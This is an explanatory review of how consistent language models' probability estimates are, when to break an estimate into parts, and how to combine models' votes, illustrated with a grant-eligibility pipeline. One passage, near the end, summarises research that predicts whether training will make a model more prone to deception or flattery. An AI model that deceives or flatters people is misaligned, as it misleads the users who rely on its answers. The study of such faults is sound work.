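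This habit can make a model seem to overestimate conjunctions when it doesn't. For example, five independent premises with an underlying probability of 90% each have a joint probability of 59%. The model would output 82% for each premise and 57% for all five together. Multiplying the five separate outputs gives 37%, which makes the 57% look 20 points too high, but 57% is much closer to the correct 59%.

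The larger models were more coherent than the smaller ones, though none was fully coherent. An average error near zero can hide individual errors, because sums that are too high for some pairs of events cancel sums that are too low for others.

### Famous problems and altered versions

The Linda problem has been in textbooks for decades, so a model may have learned the answer without being able to apply the rule elsewhere. Researchers can test for this by altering well-known problems.

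In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 classic puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one classic, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some algebra. The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which leaves them all maroon.

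For 64 of the altered puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 97 classic puzzles | 97 altered puzzles | 64 altered puzzles | Same 64 in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 49% | 55% | 63% |
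| o1 | 87% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% | 75% | 80% |

All the models did worse on the easy versions than on the hard originals. Moving the easy puzzles to a new setting without changing their logic raised scores by 5 to 19 points across the nine models in that test, so the familiar wording was part of the problem. GPT-4o also brought irrelevant material from the original puzzles into 76 of its 97 written solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 34. But familiar wording doesn't explain all the errors, because o1 still got 41% of the puzzles wrong in the new setting.

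These puzzles cover logic and mathematics in general. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested conjunctions specifically, on a system called Jev. Jev picks one of several options and returns a probability for each, rather than writing text, so that other software can act on the result. One question asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. The researchers collected 500 responses to the original problem and 500 to an edited version. Each option came first in half of the responses.

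Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original version and wrong in all 500 to the edited version. On the edited version, it gave the correct option an average probability of 2% to 3%, so its stated probabilities did not indicate the mistake.

Asking one question 500 times shows that Jev's answer is stable, but gives little evidence of how it handles other conjunctions. So the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of the responses, slightly worse than choosing at random between the two options. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. On two others, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% depending on the order of the options.

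A memorised answer would explain why Jev did so well on the original version, but Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't establish this. Memorising that one problem also wouldn't explain the eleven new scenarios that Jev always got right. The evidence for memorisation is stronger in the puzzle study, where the same logic became easier once the wording no longer resembled the original.

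A correct answer to the Linda problem is weak evidence that a model will handle grant conditions correctly. A developer should test the model on statements from the pipeline, such as "the applicant is a charity" and "the applicant is a charity with an income under £500,000".

### From "probably each" to "probably both"

The benchmark of verbal inferences by Hasan and colleagues includes the invalid step from "probably each" to "probably both". The lottery paradox is an extreme case of this step. The benchmark also includes the valid reverse step, from "probably both" to "probably each".

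The invalid inference was worded in two ways, with either two people at the same event or one person doing two things. For the valid inference, the question was about either the first or the second person named. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for questions without negation.

| Model | Rejects "probably both", two people | Rejects "probably both", one person | Accepts "probably each", first name | Accepts "probably each", second name |
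|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 100% | 82% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 94% | 23% | 66% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 4% | 90% | 98% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Average of 29 models | 52% | 39% | 85% | 89% |

GPT-5.4-mini looks reliable when judged only on the invalid inference, but it also rejected the valid one in most cases where the question was about the first person. It tends to answer "no", while the smallest Qwen model answers "yes" to almost everything. A test needs both valid and invalid inferences to distinguish these habits from an understanding of probability.

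The second wording may be unfair to some models. In Hasan and colleagues' example, Savir will probably attend the event and will probably give a presentation. If the presentation is at the event, giving it means attending, so Savir will probably do both. Sonnet's drop from 96% to 56% may therefore partly reflect ordinary background knowledge. A pipeline needs such knowledge when its premises are linked, but should express it as a conditional probability.

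### Direct answers against sums over hidden states

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven much newer models with numerical answers. The test uses the *law of total probability*:

P(X) = sum over all states z of P(z) × P(X given z)

Here z is something the model can't observe and has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful. In one example, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt includes their track records. The correct probability is 25.8% that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The sum over both cases is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which matches the correct direct answer of 30.7%.

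Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Potash measures a model's incoherence as the gap, in log-odds, between its direct answer and the sum calculated from its other answers. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points and a gap of 0.37 is about 9.

The main comparison covers 90 items, some about news sources and others about faults in machines. The rest each give a claim that is true only if all of its subclaims are, along with reports on the subclaims from sources of varying reliability. The claims came from HoVer, a fact-checking collection, with the real names replaced by invented ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Some items state every probability, and others use only words such as "usually".

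A gap can have two causes. The model's answers may change with the wording of the question, or its judgments may be inconsistent however one asks. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Gaps of +0.6, −0.5 and −0.1 average zero, which suggests wording noise. Gaps of +0.6, +0.5 and +0.4 suggest persistent incoherence. The size of the persistent part comes from:

persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − noise variance / 3

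The last term removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Wording noise | Average lean | Mean gap on conjunctions described in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | +0.01 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | +0.08 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | +0.05 | 0.37 |
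| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | +0.14 | 0.80 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were coherent to within 2 percentage points on average. Persistent incoherence was statistically detectable in Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek, and at a low level in GPT. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its mean gap because it was almost exact on most items but far off on some, and squaring gives large gaps more weight.

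Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging its answers over several wordings would remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini's gaps varied just as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging wouldn't make its answers consistent.

Conjunctions caused the most trouble. When the problems were described in words, Gemini's mean gap was 0.08 on machine faults and 0.64 on conjunctions, while Haiku's was 0.11 and 0.80. Vague wording therefore can't be the main difficulty. This result is the most relevant one for a pipeline because an "eligible" verdict is a conjunction, and some models that handle one uncertain fact well become inconsistent when several facts must all be true.

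The models also leaned in opposite directions. A positive lean means the direct answer was higher than the sum. Haiku's lean was +0.22 on conjunctions with every probability stated, and DeepSeek's was +0.19 on those described in words. A model that overestimated conjunctions, as Bar-Hillel's subjects did, would lean this way. But Gemini's lean on conjunctions described in words was −0.32, so not all language models lean this way. Even for a single model, subtracting a constant would help little, because most of the persistent gap varied from item to item.

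### What a gap says about accuracy

In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. Some of this link is unavoidable, since two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But a developer can measure the gap without any checked answers, and could use it to choose which files an officer should look at first.

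The gap doesn't show which of the two figures is wrong. When Gemini's answers disagreed strongly, its direct answer was usually the worse one, with an average error of 1.68 against 1.25 for the sum. Haiku showed the opposite pattern, with an average error of 0.89 for the direct answer and 1.41 for the sum.

Simpler checks would have missed most of these problems, since each model's probabilities for the possible states of a hidden fact nearly always added up to 1. More reasoning didn't help. The two most coherent models wrote the least, 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. When one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer than another did, its answers weren't more coherent.

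Potash also tested questions about cause and effect. One asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if a technician charged it slowly, regardless of its production line. DeepSeek answered 67%, the rate among batteries that had been charged slowly. That is too high because most of those batteries came from the better line. DeepSeek's own answers to the component questions implied the correct figure, 60.5%. Such errors were rare, and most models' answers to these questions were coherent.

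The estimates of persistent incoherence are rough because they rest on only 83 comparisons. For Opus, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.14. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, with Grok on low and GLM and DeepSeek on high. When the evidence was given in words, the "true" answer depended on hidden numbers behind words like "usually", so part of the measured error there comes from differences in how models interpret such words. That doesn't affect the coherence results, which compare each model only with itself.

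Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of someone who thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails. The two add up to 100%, but each is off by 10 percentage points. In Potash's test, direct answers with a gap of 0.1 or less still had an average error of 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds, depending on the model, which is about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

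The same can happen with the grant. If a model assigns 97% to each of five independent premises and 86% to the verdict, its figures fit together even when such premises hold only 90% of the time. A coherence check can't detect this overconfidence because it is consistent across the figures. With five premises at 90%, the laws of probability also allow any probability from 50% to 90% for the verdict, and only checked applications can show which is right.

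### Checking and repairing forecasts

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because the outcome may not be known for months. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paleka and colleagues had earlier proposed such checks as a way to evaluate forecasters, and had found that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency through *arbitrage*, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives "eligible" 70% and "ineligible" 50%, and would pay 70p and 50p for bets that each return £1 if correct. Someone could sell the forecaster both bets for £1.20 and pay out exactly £1, keeping 20p whatever the outcome.

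The simplest repair is to move the forecasts to the nearest consistent figures, which here are 60% and 40%. This reduces the total squared error from 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if the applicant is eligible, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if not.

But making forecasts consistent can make one of them worse. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second can't be more likely than the first, so the nearest consistent figures are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right before the adjustment and is now 5 points too high. The total squared error is still smaller, but someone who needed only the first forecast is worse off.

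Yuan and colleagues use the forecaster's reasoning to decide which figure to move. Their method has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original one. They include its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series in which each event implies the next.
2. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecasts each question separately and explains its reasoning.
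3. A smaller model reads all the related questions, forecasts and explanations together, and gives a revised probability for each.

The researchers trained the smaller model on past questions, with penalties for inaccuracy, inconsistency, and moving far from the original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 later questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

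| Method | Brier score | Sums that should equal 1 | Series in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent figures | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate, so consistency is a poor target on its own. The explanations evidently matter, because the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7% without them. Averaging ten forecasts gave about 70% of the gain in accuracy without any training, so it is the obvious first thing to try.

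Platt scaling, which multiplies and shifts log-odds, made the forecasts less consistent. The shift is probably the cause, because it moves the probabilities of an event and its opposite in the same direction, so they no longer add up to 1. A developer who corrects a pipeline's confidences this way should apply the correction to only one of the two probabilities and subtract the result from 1 to get the other.

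In the original forecasts, the probabilities of an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. The trained model reduced this error to about 7 points. The method handles only the three kinds of relationship in its first step. It can enforce the rule that "eligible" is no more likely than "is a charity", but it doesn't check how the five premises combine.

### Identities to test on a pipeline

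The developer should ask for each probability in a separate call that doesn't include the earlier answers. If code calculates the verdict's probability by multiplying the premises, the result can never be higher than any one of them, so the developer should also ask a model for the overall probability directly. These checks suit the grant pipeline:

- The probabilities that the applicant is a charity and that it isn't add up to 1.
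- The probability that all five conditions hold is no higher than that of the least likely condition.
- It is also no lower than 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each condition fails.
- An income under £400,000 is no more likely than an income under £500,000.
- The probability that the charity and income conditions both hold equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Swapping the two conditions gives the same result.
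- The probabilities of the two conditions add up to the probability that both hold plus the probability that at least one does.
- The probability that the income condition holds equals the sum over a hidden fact, such as whether the accounts on file are up to date.

Small gaps are normal, so the developer should ask some questions in several wordings to see how much the answers vary with wording alone. Suppose that, averaged over three wordings, a model assigns a probability of 90% to the charity condition, 90% to the income condition, and only 75% to both together. This fails the third check, applied here to two conditions, because if each fails 10% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time. The developer can send that file to an officer, who has to read the documents to find out which of the three figures is wrong.

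## Deciding whether to break an estimate into parts

A *direct estimate* is a single judgment about the whole question. *Decomposition* means estimating the parts separately and combining them by a rule, such as multiplication. When a model estimates a verdict both ways, the two results often disagree, and a coherence check doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Researchers have compared the two approaches since the 1970s, but most of the experiments concern quantities, such as the number of car accidents in a year, and their results apply only partly to probabilities.

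### Why errors in a product can cancel

Suppose the foundation wants to know how many hours a year its staff would need to read every document that applicants send. An officer estimates the number of applications, the number of documents in each and the minutes per document, then multiplies the three estimates.

| | Applications | Documents in each | Minutes per document | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
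| True values | 2,000 | 10 | 6 | 2,000 |
| Errors in different directions | 3,000 | 5 | 7 | 1,750 |
| Errors in the same direction | 3,000 | 20 | 7 | 7,000 |

In the second row, the officer overestimates the number of applications by 50% and underestimates the number of documents by half, yet the total is only 12.5% too low. In the third row, the officer's estimate of the number of documents is twice the true figure, and the total is 3.5 times what it should be. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give a milder case in which two components are each 20% too high and their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

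Errors usually cancel only in part. If three factors are each typically off by a factor of two and their errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3 (2^√3). If the errors are all in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 8. The product is usually less accurate than its factors, so splitting an estimate helps only if the direct estimate would be even less accurate than the product. With ten such factors and independent errors, the direct estimate would typically have to be off by a factor of more than about 9 for splitting to help.

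Errors can cancel only if they have a direction. A wrong subanswer about charity status can't make up for a wrong one about income, so cancellation is not a reason to split a question into yes-or-no subanswers in a pipeline. The argument applies in part to stated probabilities, since one that is too high can offset one that is too low. A shared cause of error helps when every subanswer must be right, but it makes a product of quantities less accurate if it pushes every factor the same way.

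### Experiments with quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School. Half estimated each quantity directly, and half answered a list of smaller questions from which the researchers calculated it. One quantity was the number of packs of Polaroid colour film used in the United States in 1970. Its smaller questions covered the population, family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those families with a Polaroid, the packs used per owner, and the share of film that was colour. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the lists of questions before they knew the answers.

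The researchers scored each answer by its *error ratio*, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. The students were in three groups, two of which answered all five questions. The table gives the range of the groups' median scores.

| Question | True answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
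| Families in the US | 57 million | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.7 million | 5.3–5.9 | 2.2–6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 5.1–21 | 2.1–7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 9.0–103 | 2.1–7.4 |
| Postcards sent in a radio contest | 66.5 million | 351–831 | 148–185 |

Splitting the estimate into parts gave a lower median error in 11 of the 13 comparisons, with one tie and one slightly worse result. Nine of the differences were statistically significant. Splitting also prevented many very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates. Splitting helped most on the questions that students found hardest.

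The size of the gain is less certain. The direct tobacco question had a median error ratio of 103 in one group and 9 in another, and each median came from only about 25 students. On the postcard question, even the split estimates were very inaccurate, probably because students still had to guess how many cards each participant wrote. MacGregor and Armstrong add that the 1975 article misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and that later papers repeated the error.

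In 1988, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 16 similar questions, such as the value of cars imported into the US in a year, and again found that splitting improved accuracy. MacGregor and Armstrong then reanalysed both studies to find which questions had benefited. They called a quantity extreme if it had more than seven digits, and measured uncertainty in the 1988 study by the spread of people's estimates.

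| Kind of question | Study | Questions | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme and uncertain | 1988 | 6 | 99.3 | 3.0 |
| Extreme and uncertain | 1975 | 3 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| Neither | 1988 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Neither | 1975 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

Splitting helped on all nine extreme and uncertain questions but made no overall difference on the other six. The 1988 ratios look more dramatic partly because they compare a group's average with the truth, whereas the 1975 ratios describe individuals.

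The reanalysis can't show whether splitting helps because a quantity is large or because it is uncertain, since it leaves out six of the 21 questions and the other 15 are either high on both or low on both. The question about families suggests that a large quantity isn't enough for splitting to help. Its answer is 57 million, but students already knew it to within about 40%, so there was little error for splitting to reduce.

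MacGregor and Armstrong also ran their own experiment with 280 people who had answered an advertisement in a University of Oregon newspaper. They report 1,078 estimates on ten questions, but the sample sizes in their results add up to 986. This time they counted any number with seven or more digits as extreme.

| Question | True answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
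| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
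| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error on five of the six large quantities and increased it on three of the four small ones. Three of the five reductions were individually statistically significant, as was the increase for Argentine immigrants. MacGregor and Armstrong report a typical gain of roughly 20-fold on large quantities, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives error reductions by factors of 1.7 and 6.6 on the two middle questions.

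The question about immigrants shows how a split can fail. Its answer has only four digits, but the calculation included the population of the United States, and participants' median estimate of the population was off by a factor of two. Participants also disagreed about each part as much as about the whole. The researchers had assumed that participants would know the population. In practice, an analyst would look it up.

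Participants also gave the probability that each answer was within 10% of the truth. For direct estimates, they expected this of 38.9% of their answers, but it was true of only 10.9%. For split estimates, they expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. Overconfidence fell from 28 points to about 24, entirely because people were less confident. Splitting prevented enormous errors on some questions, but it didn't bring more answers within 10% of the truth.

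### From quantities to probabilities

In *Divide and conquer*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked some people to estimate five points of a probability distribution for each of several almanac quantities. One point was the value that the quantity had an even chance of exceeding. Others did this for each quantity's components. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, these participants found the components easier to estimate than the whole, but people in Oregon who received the split version felt they knew less about the topic.

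Hora, Dodd and Hora also studied splitting that year, in probability assessments of quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong cite the study's finding that splitting was more accurate for three quantities with at least eight digits, one of them a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. This agrees with the other results on large numbers, but a forecaster can't use it to decide whether to split a question like "will the board fund this application?"

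The probability of a single event can't be large, but it can be extremely small. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that tiny chances, such as that of dying from botulism next year, might also count as extreme, but they didn't test any. For ordinary probabilities, the main theoretical argument for splitting concerns *random error*, the scatter in the answers one person would give to the same question on different days. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives a formula for the random error of a split estimate from the properties of its parts, and compares that error with the error of a direct estimate.

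A simple case shows what such a comparison involves. Suppose an officer estimates the chance of funding by considering whether the foundation's budget will grow:

P(funded) = P(grows) × P(funded if it grows) + P(doesn't grow) × P(funded if it doesn't)

If a budget has a 50% chance of growing, and the chance of funding is 80% if it grows and 40% if it doesn't, the overall chance of funding is 60%. If every judgment has an independent random error of 5 points, a direct estimate is off by 5 points, while an estimate split into these three parts is off by 4.1, because averaging the two conditional estimates cancels some of their error. But if the conditional chances were 95% and 5%, the result would depend heavily on the budget estimate, and the split estimate would be off by 5.7 points.

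Multiplying high probabilities leaves less room for error in each one. With five independent premises at 90%, random errors of 5 points in each produce an error of about 7 points in the product. To match a direct estimate with an error of 5 points, each premise would need an error of about 3.4 points or less. This calculation covers only random error. If direct estimates of conjunctions are also consistently too high, as Bar-Hillel's bets with marbles suggest, splitting could still be better.

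In *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) tested splitting a probability into estimates that are conditional on a related event, like the budget here. In two experiments, they found split estimates more reliable and more accurate than direct ones. They attribute this to less random error and fewer overly extreme probabilities. This is better evidence for splitting probabilities than any study of tobacco or wheat, but it concerns this kind of conditional estimate, not a long list of premises that must all hold.

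A forecaster could also use more than two scenarios for the budget. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses how many to use when forecasting quantities. Earlier analyses assumed that people's estimates stay equally precise however many scenarios there are, which is unrealistic because each extra scenario requires another judgment about a narrower case. Under more realistic assumptions, splitting is always worthwhile in some situations, never worthwhile in others, and in the rest helps only when the number of scenarios is close to the best one.

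### The evidence on multiplied forecasts

None of these experiments tested Silver's procedure of multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post, reviews the evidence for it, relying mainly on a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group. The successes they list come from extending data series. In one, people did better when they estimated the trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately, and in another, when they estimated the effects of special events separately rather than together.

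Lawrence and colleagues also cite Goodwin and Wright's warning that splitting an estimate can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra judgments tire the forecaster. The reviewer concludes that studies of data series provide little evidence about multiplying probabilities, and counts the conceptual objections to multiplying them, such as the multiple-stage fallacy, as evidence against it.

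One reply cites superforecasters, who had exceptional records in the forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied. One of the "ten commandments" drawn from their practice is to split a question into parts. A follow-up comment adds that nobody seems to have tested the commandments in a randomised trial. Good forecasters may split questions but succeed for other reasons, so their practice is a reason to try the method but not much evidence that it works.

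Another commenter points to sports betting, where it seems natural to calculate a team's chance of winning the World Cup from its chance of winning each match. Results from many earlier matches can inform those chances, much as counts do for a conversion funnel. A third commenter thinks asking people to split a question makes them think about it longer, so even if their estimates improve, the extra thought might be the cause.

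Another reply pointed out that the evidence against splitting is just as weak, and the reviewer changed the title to the fairer *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*. The reviewer also proposed an experiment in which four people would make 70 forecasts in under six hours, some split and some not. Seventy forecasts would almost certainly be too few, judging by what researchers have since found with language models.

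### Split and direct estimates by language models

The easiest way to get a forecast broken into parts is to ask for one in the prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.1 405B, using 100 questions about events in December 2024. The control prompt asked only for a probability.

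| Prompt | Change in Brier score from the control |
|---|---|
| Time decomposition | −0.008 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 |
| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from guessed factors) | +0.008 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Only the Bayesian reasoning prompt had a statistically significant effect, and it made the forecasts worse. It moved forecasts furthest from 50%, so the models became more confident without becoming more accurate. The results for the other three prompts are consistent with no effect or a small one in either direction. Each forecast came from a single query, so the model had to combine any subanswers itself. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may split a question without being prompted.

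In one part of their study of numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič had small open models either reason to an answer themselves or list the factors for a program to multiply. Using the program made the average error ratio about 3.5 times as large and raised the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 from 51.5% to 66.9%. Giving the models a list of reference values made the results even worse.

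This is surprising because the small models had the weakness that splitting is supposed to correct. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if pulled towards a number near two million. Fortuna and Bertalanič think the models chose the wrong factors, which correct arithmetic can't fix. A single guess also tends to stay near familiar numbers, whereas a product of several wrong factors can be far too large or too small. In another condition, five models each used a different template to split the problem. This reduced the error by 4.6%, but the reduction was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

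Answers to subquestions can also serve as background for a direct estimate. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts on 500 questions with and without this help. For each question, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini then read these forecasts along with the original research and gave an overall probability. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

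They call this improvement significant, but the evidence is borderline. When they resampled the questions 10,000 times, the forecasts with subquestions were better in 94.4% of the samples, while a conventional two-sided test would require about 97.5%. Those forecasts also used extra research, done two days after the main research, so the gain may come from more or newer information. The components of the Brier score suggest that the subquestions and extra research improved calibration (the penalty for miscalibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008), while the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

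The clearest result on how to combine the parts comes from a more unusual task. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, predict whether further training on a given dataset will make a model more prone to a fault such as deception or flattery. They split the prediction into four signals:

- how often the fault appeared after earlier training runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards that fault, as scored by a language model that inspects it
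- the highest such score for any fault
- how often the model already shows the fault before training

A logistic regression learned how to weight these signals from past training runs on 12 weaker models. On 426 cases with five stronger models and new datasets, it had a Brier score of 0.134 and an AUROC of 0.801. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in its prompt, ranked the cases nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its Brier score was 0.206, which is worse than the 0.172 it would have scored by predicting 22% every time, since about 22% of the cases were positive.

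GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore use the signals to rank the cases but not to assign them accurate probabilities. A correction fitted to past outcomes, such as scaling and shifting its log-odds, might remove much of the difference. Chen and colleagues also asked 17 leading models for direct forecasts without the signals, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.653. The gap between forecasts made with and without the signals doesn't measure the value of splitting alone, because the signals contained information that the direct forecasters lacked, including the record of earlier training runs.

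Results on pipelines are mixed. King and colleagues found that multiplying the confidences of the subanswers worked better than using a single overall confidence. But Potash found that when a direct answer and a sum of subanswers disagreed strongly, the direct answer was more accurate for some models and the sum for others.

Breaking an estimate into parts also requires choosing the parts, and models may be poor at this. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to list the subquestions that would decide a forecast, then compared many forecasts of the same event to list the subquestions on which the forecasts actually disagreed. For a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that free throws would matter, but its forecasts differed over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The researchers then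 grouped similar subquestions. Over 59 games, only 13% of the groups contained subquestions from both lists, compared with 39% when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels showing which list each subquestion came from.

Reber and colleagues' result is a reason to generate several complete forecasts first and split the question where they diverge, instead of asking for a list of parts at the start. However, they didn't test whether subquestions from real disagreements lead to better forecasts. The grant pipeline doesn't need several forecasts to find its parts, because the foundation's rules determine its five premises.

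### When splitting is worth it

| Condition | Evidence from quantities | Evidence from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The whole is very large and people are unsure of it | Gains on all nine such questions in the reanalysis and five of six in Oregon | None |
| The parts are easier to estimate than the whole | Wheat met this condition and gained; Argentine immigrants didn't and lost | Follows from the arithmetic of random error |
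| Errors in the parts don't all lean the same way | Follows from the arithmetic | Follows from the arithmetic |
| The parts bring in data that a direct estimate would miss | An analyst can look up a part such as the population | Likely, from the results of Chen and colleagues and Bosse and colleagues |
| A fixed or trained rule joins the parts | Multiplication by a program made small models worse | Better calibration for Chen and colleagues, and for King and colleagues |

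The first condition has the strongest experimental support, but that support comes only from estimates of quantities. It doesn't help decide whether to split a grant verdict, whose probability may be somewhere between 50% and 95%. Splitting a verdict makes sense mainly because each condition for the grant has its own evidence, such as an entry in the register of charities, and because an officer can see which subanswer to check. These advantages remain even if the product of the subanswers' probabilities is no more accurate than a direct estimate.

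To find out which is more accurate, the developer can also ask a model for a direct probability of eligibility and compare the Brier scores of both figures on applications that staff have checked. If both figures will be corrected before use, the developer should compare the corrected figures. A few hundred applications will reveal only a large difference, since Bosse and colleagues could not confirm a difference of 0.009 even with 500 questions. If the scores are close, the split version is the better choice for an officer who has to explain a rejection.

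## Voting on the premises or voting on the conclusion

When several models answer every premise, the developer must decide how to combine their answers. In *premise-based voting*, the models vote on each premise separately, and the verdict is "yes" if every premise wins a majority. In *conclusion-based voting*, each model's answers determine its verdict, and the majority verdict wins. The two methods can give opposite verdicts from the same answers.

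### The doctrinal paradox

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives a common version, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
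|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

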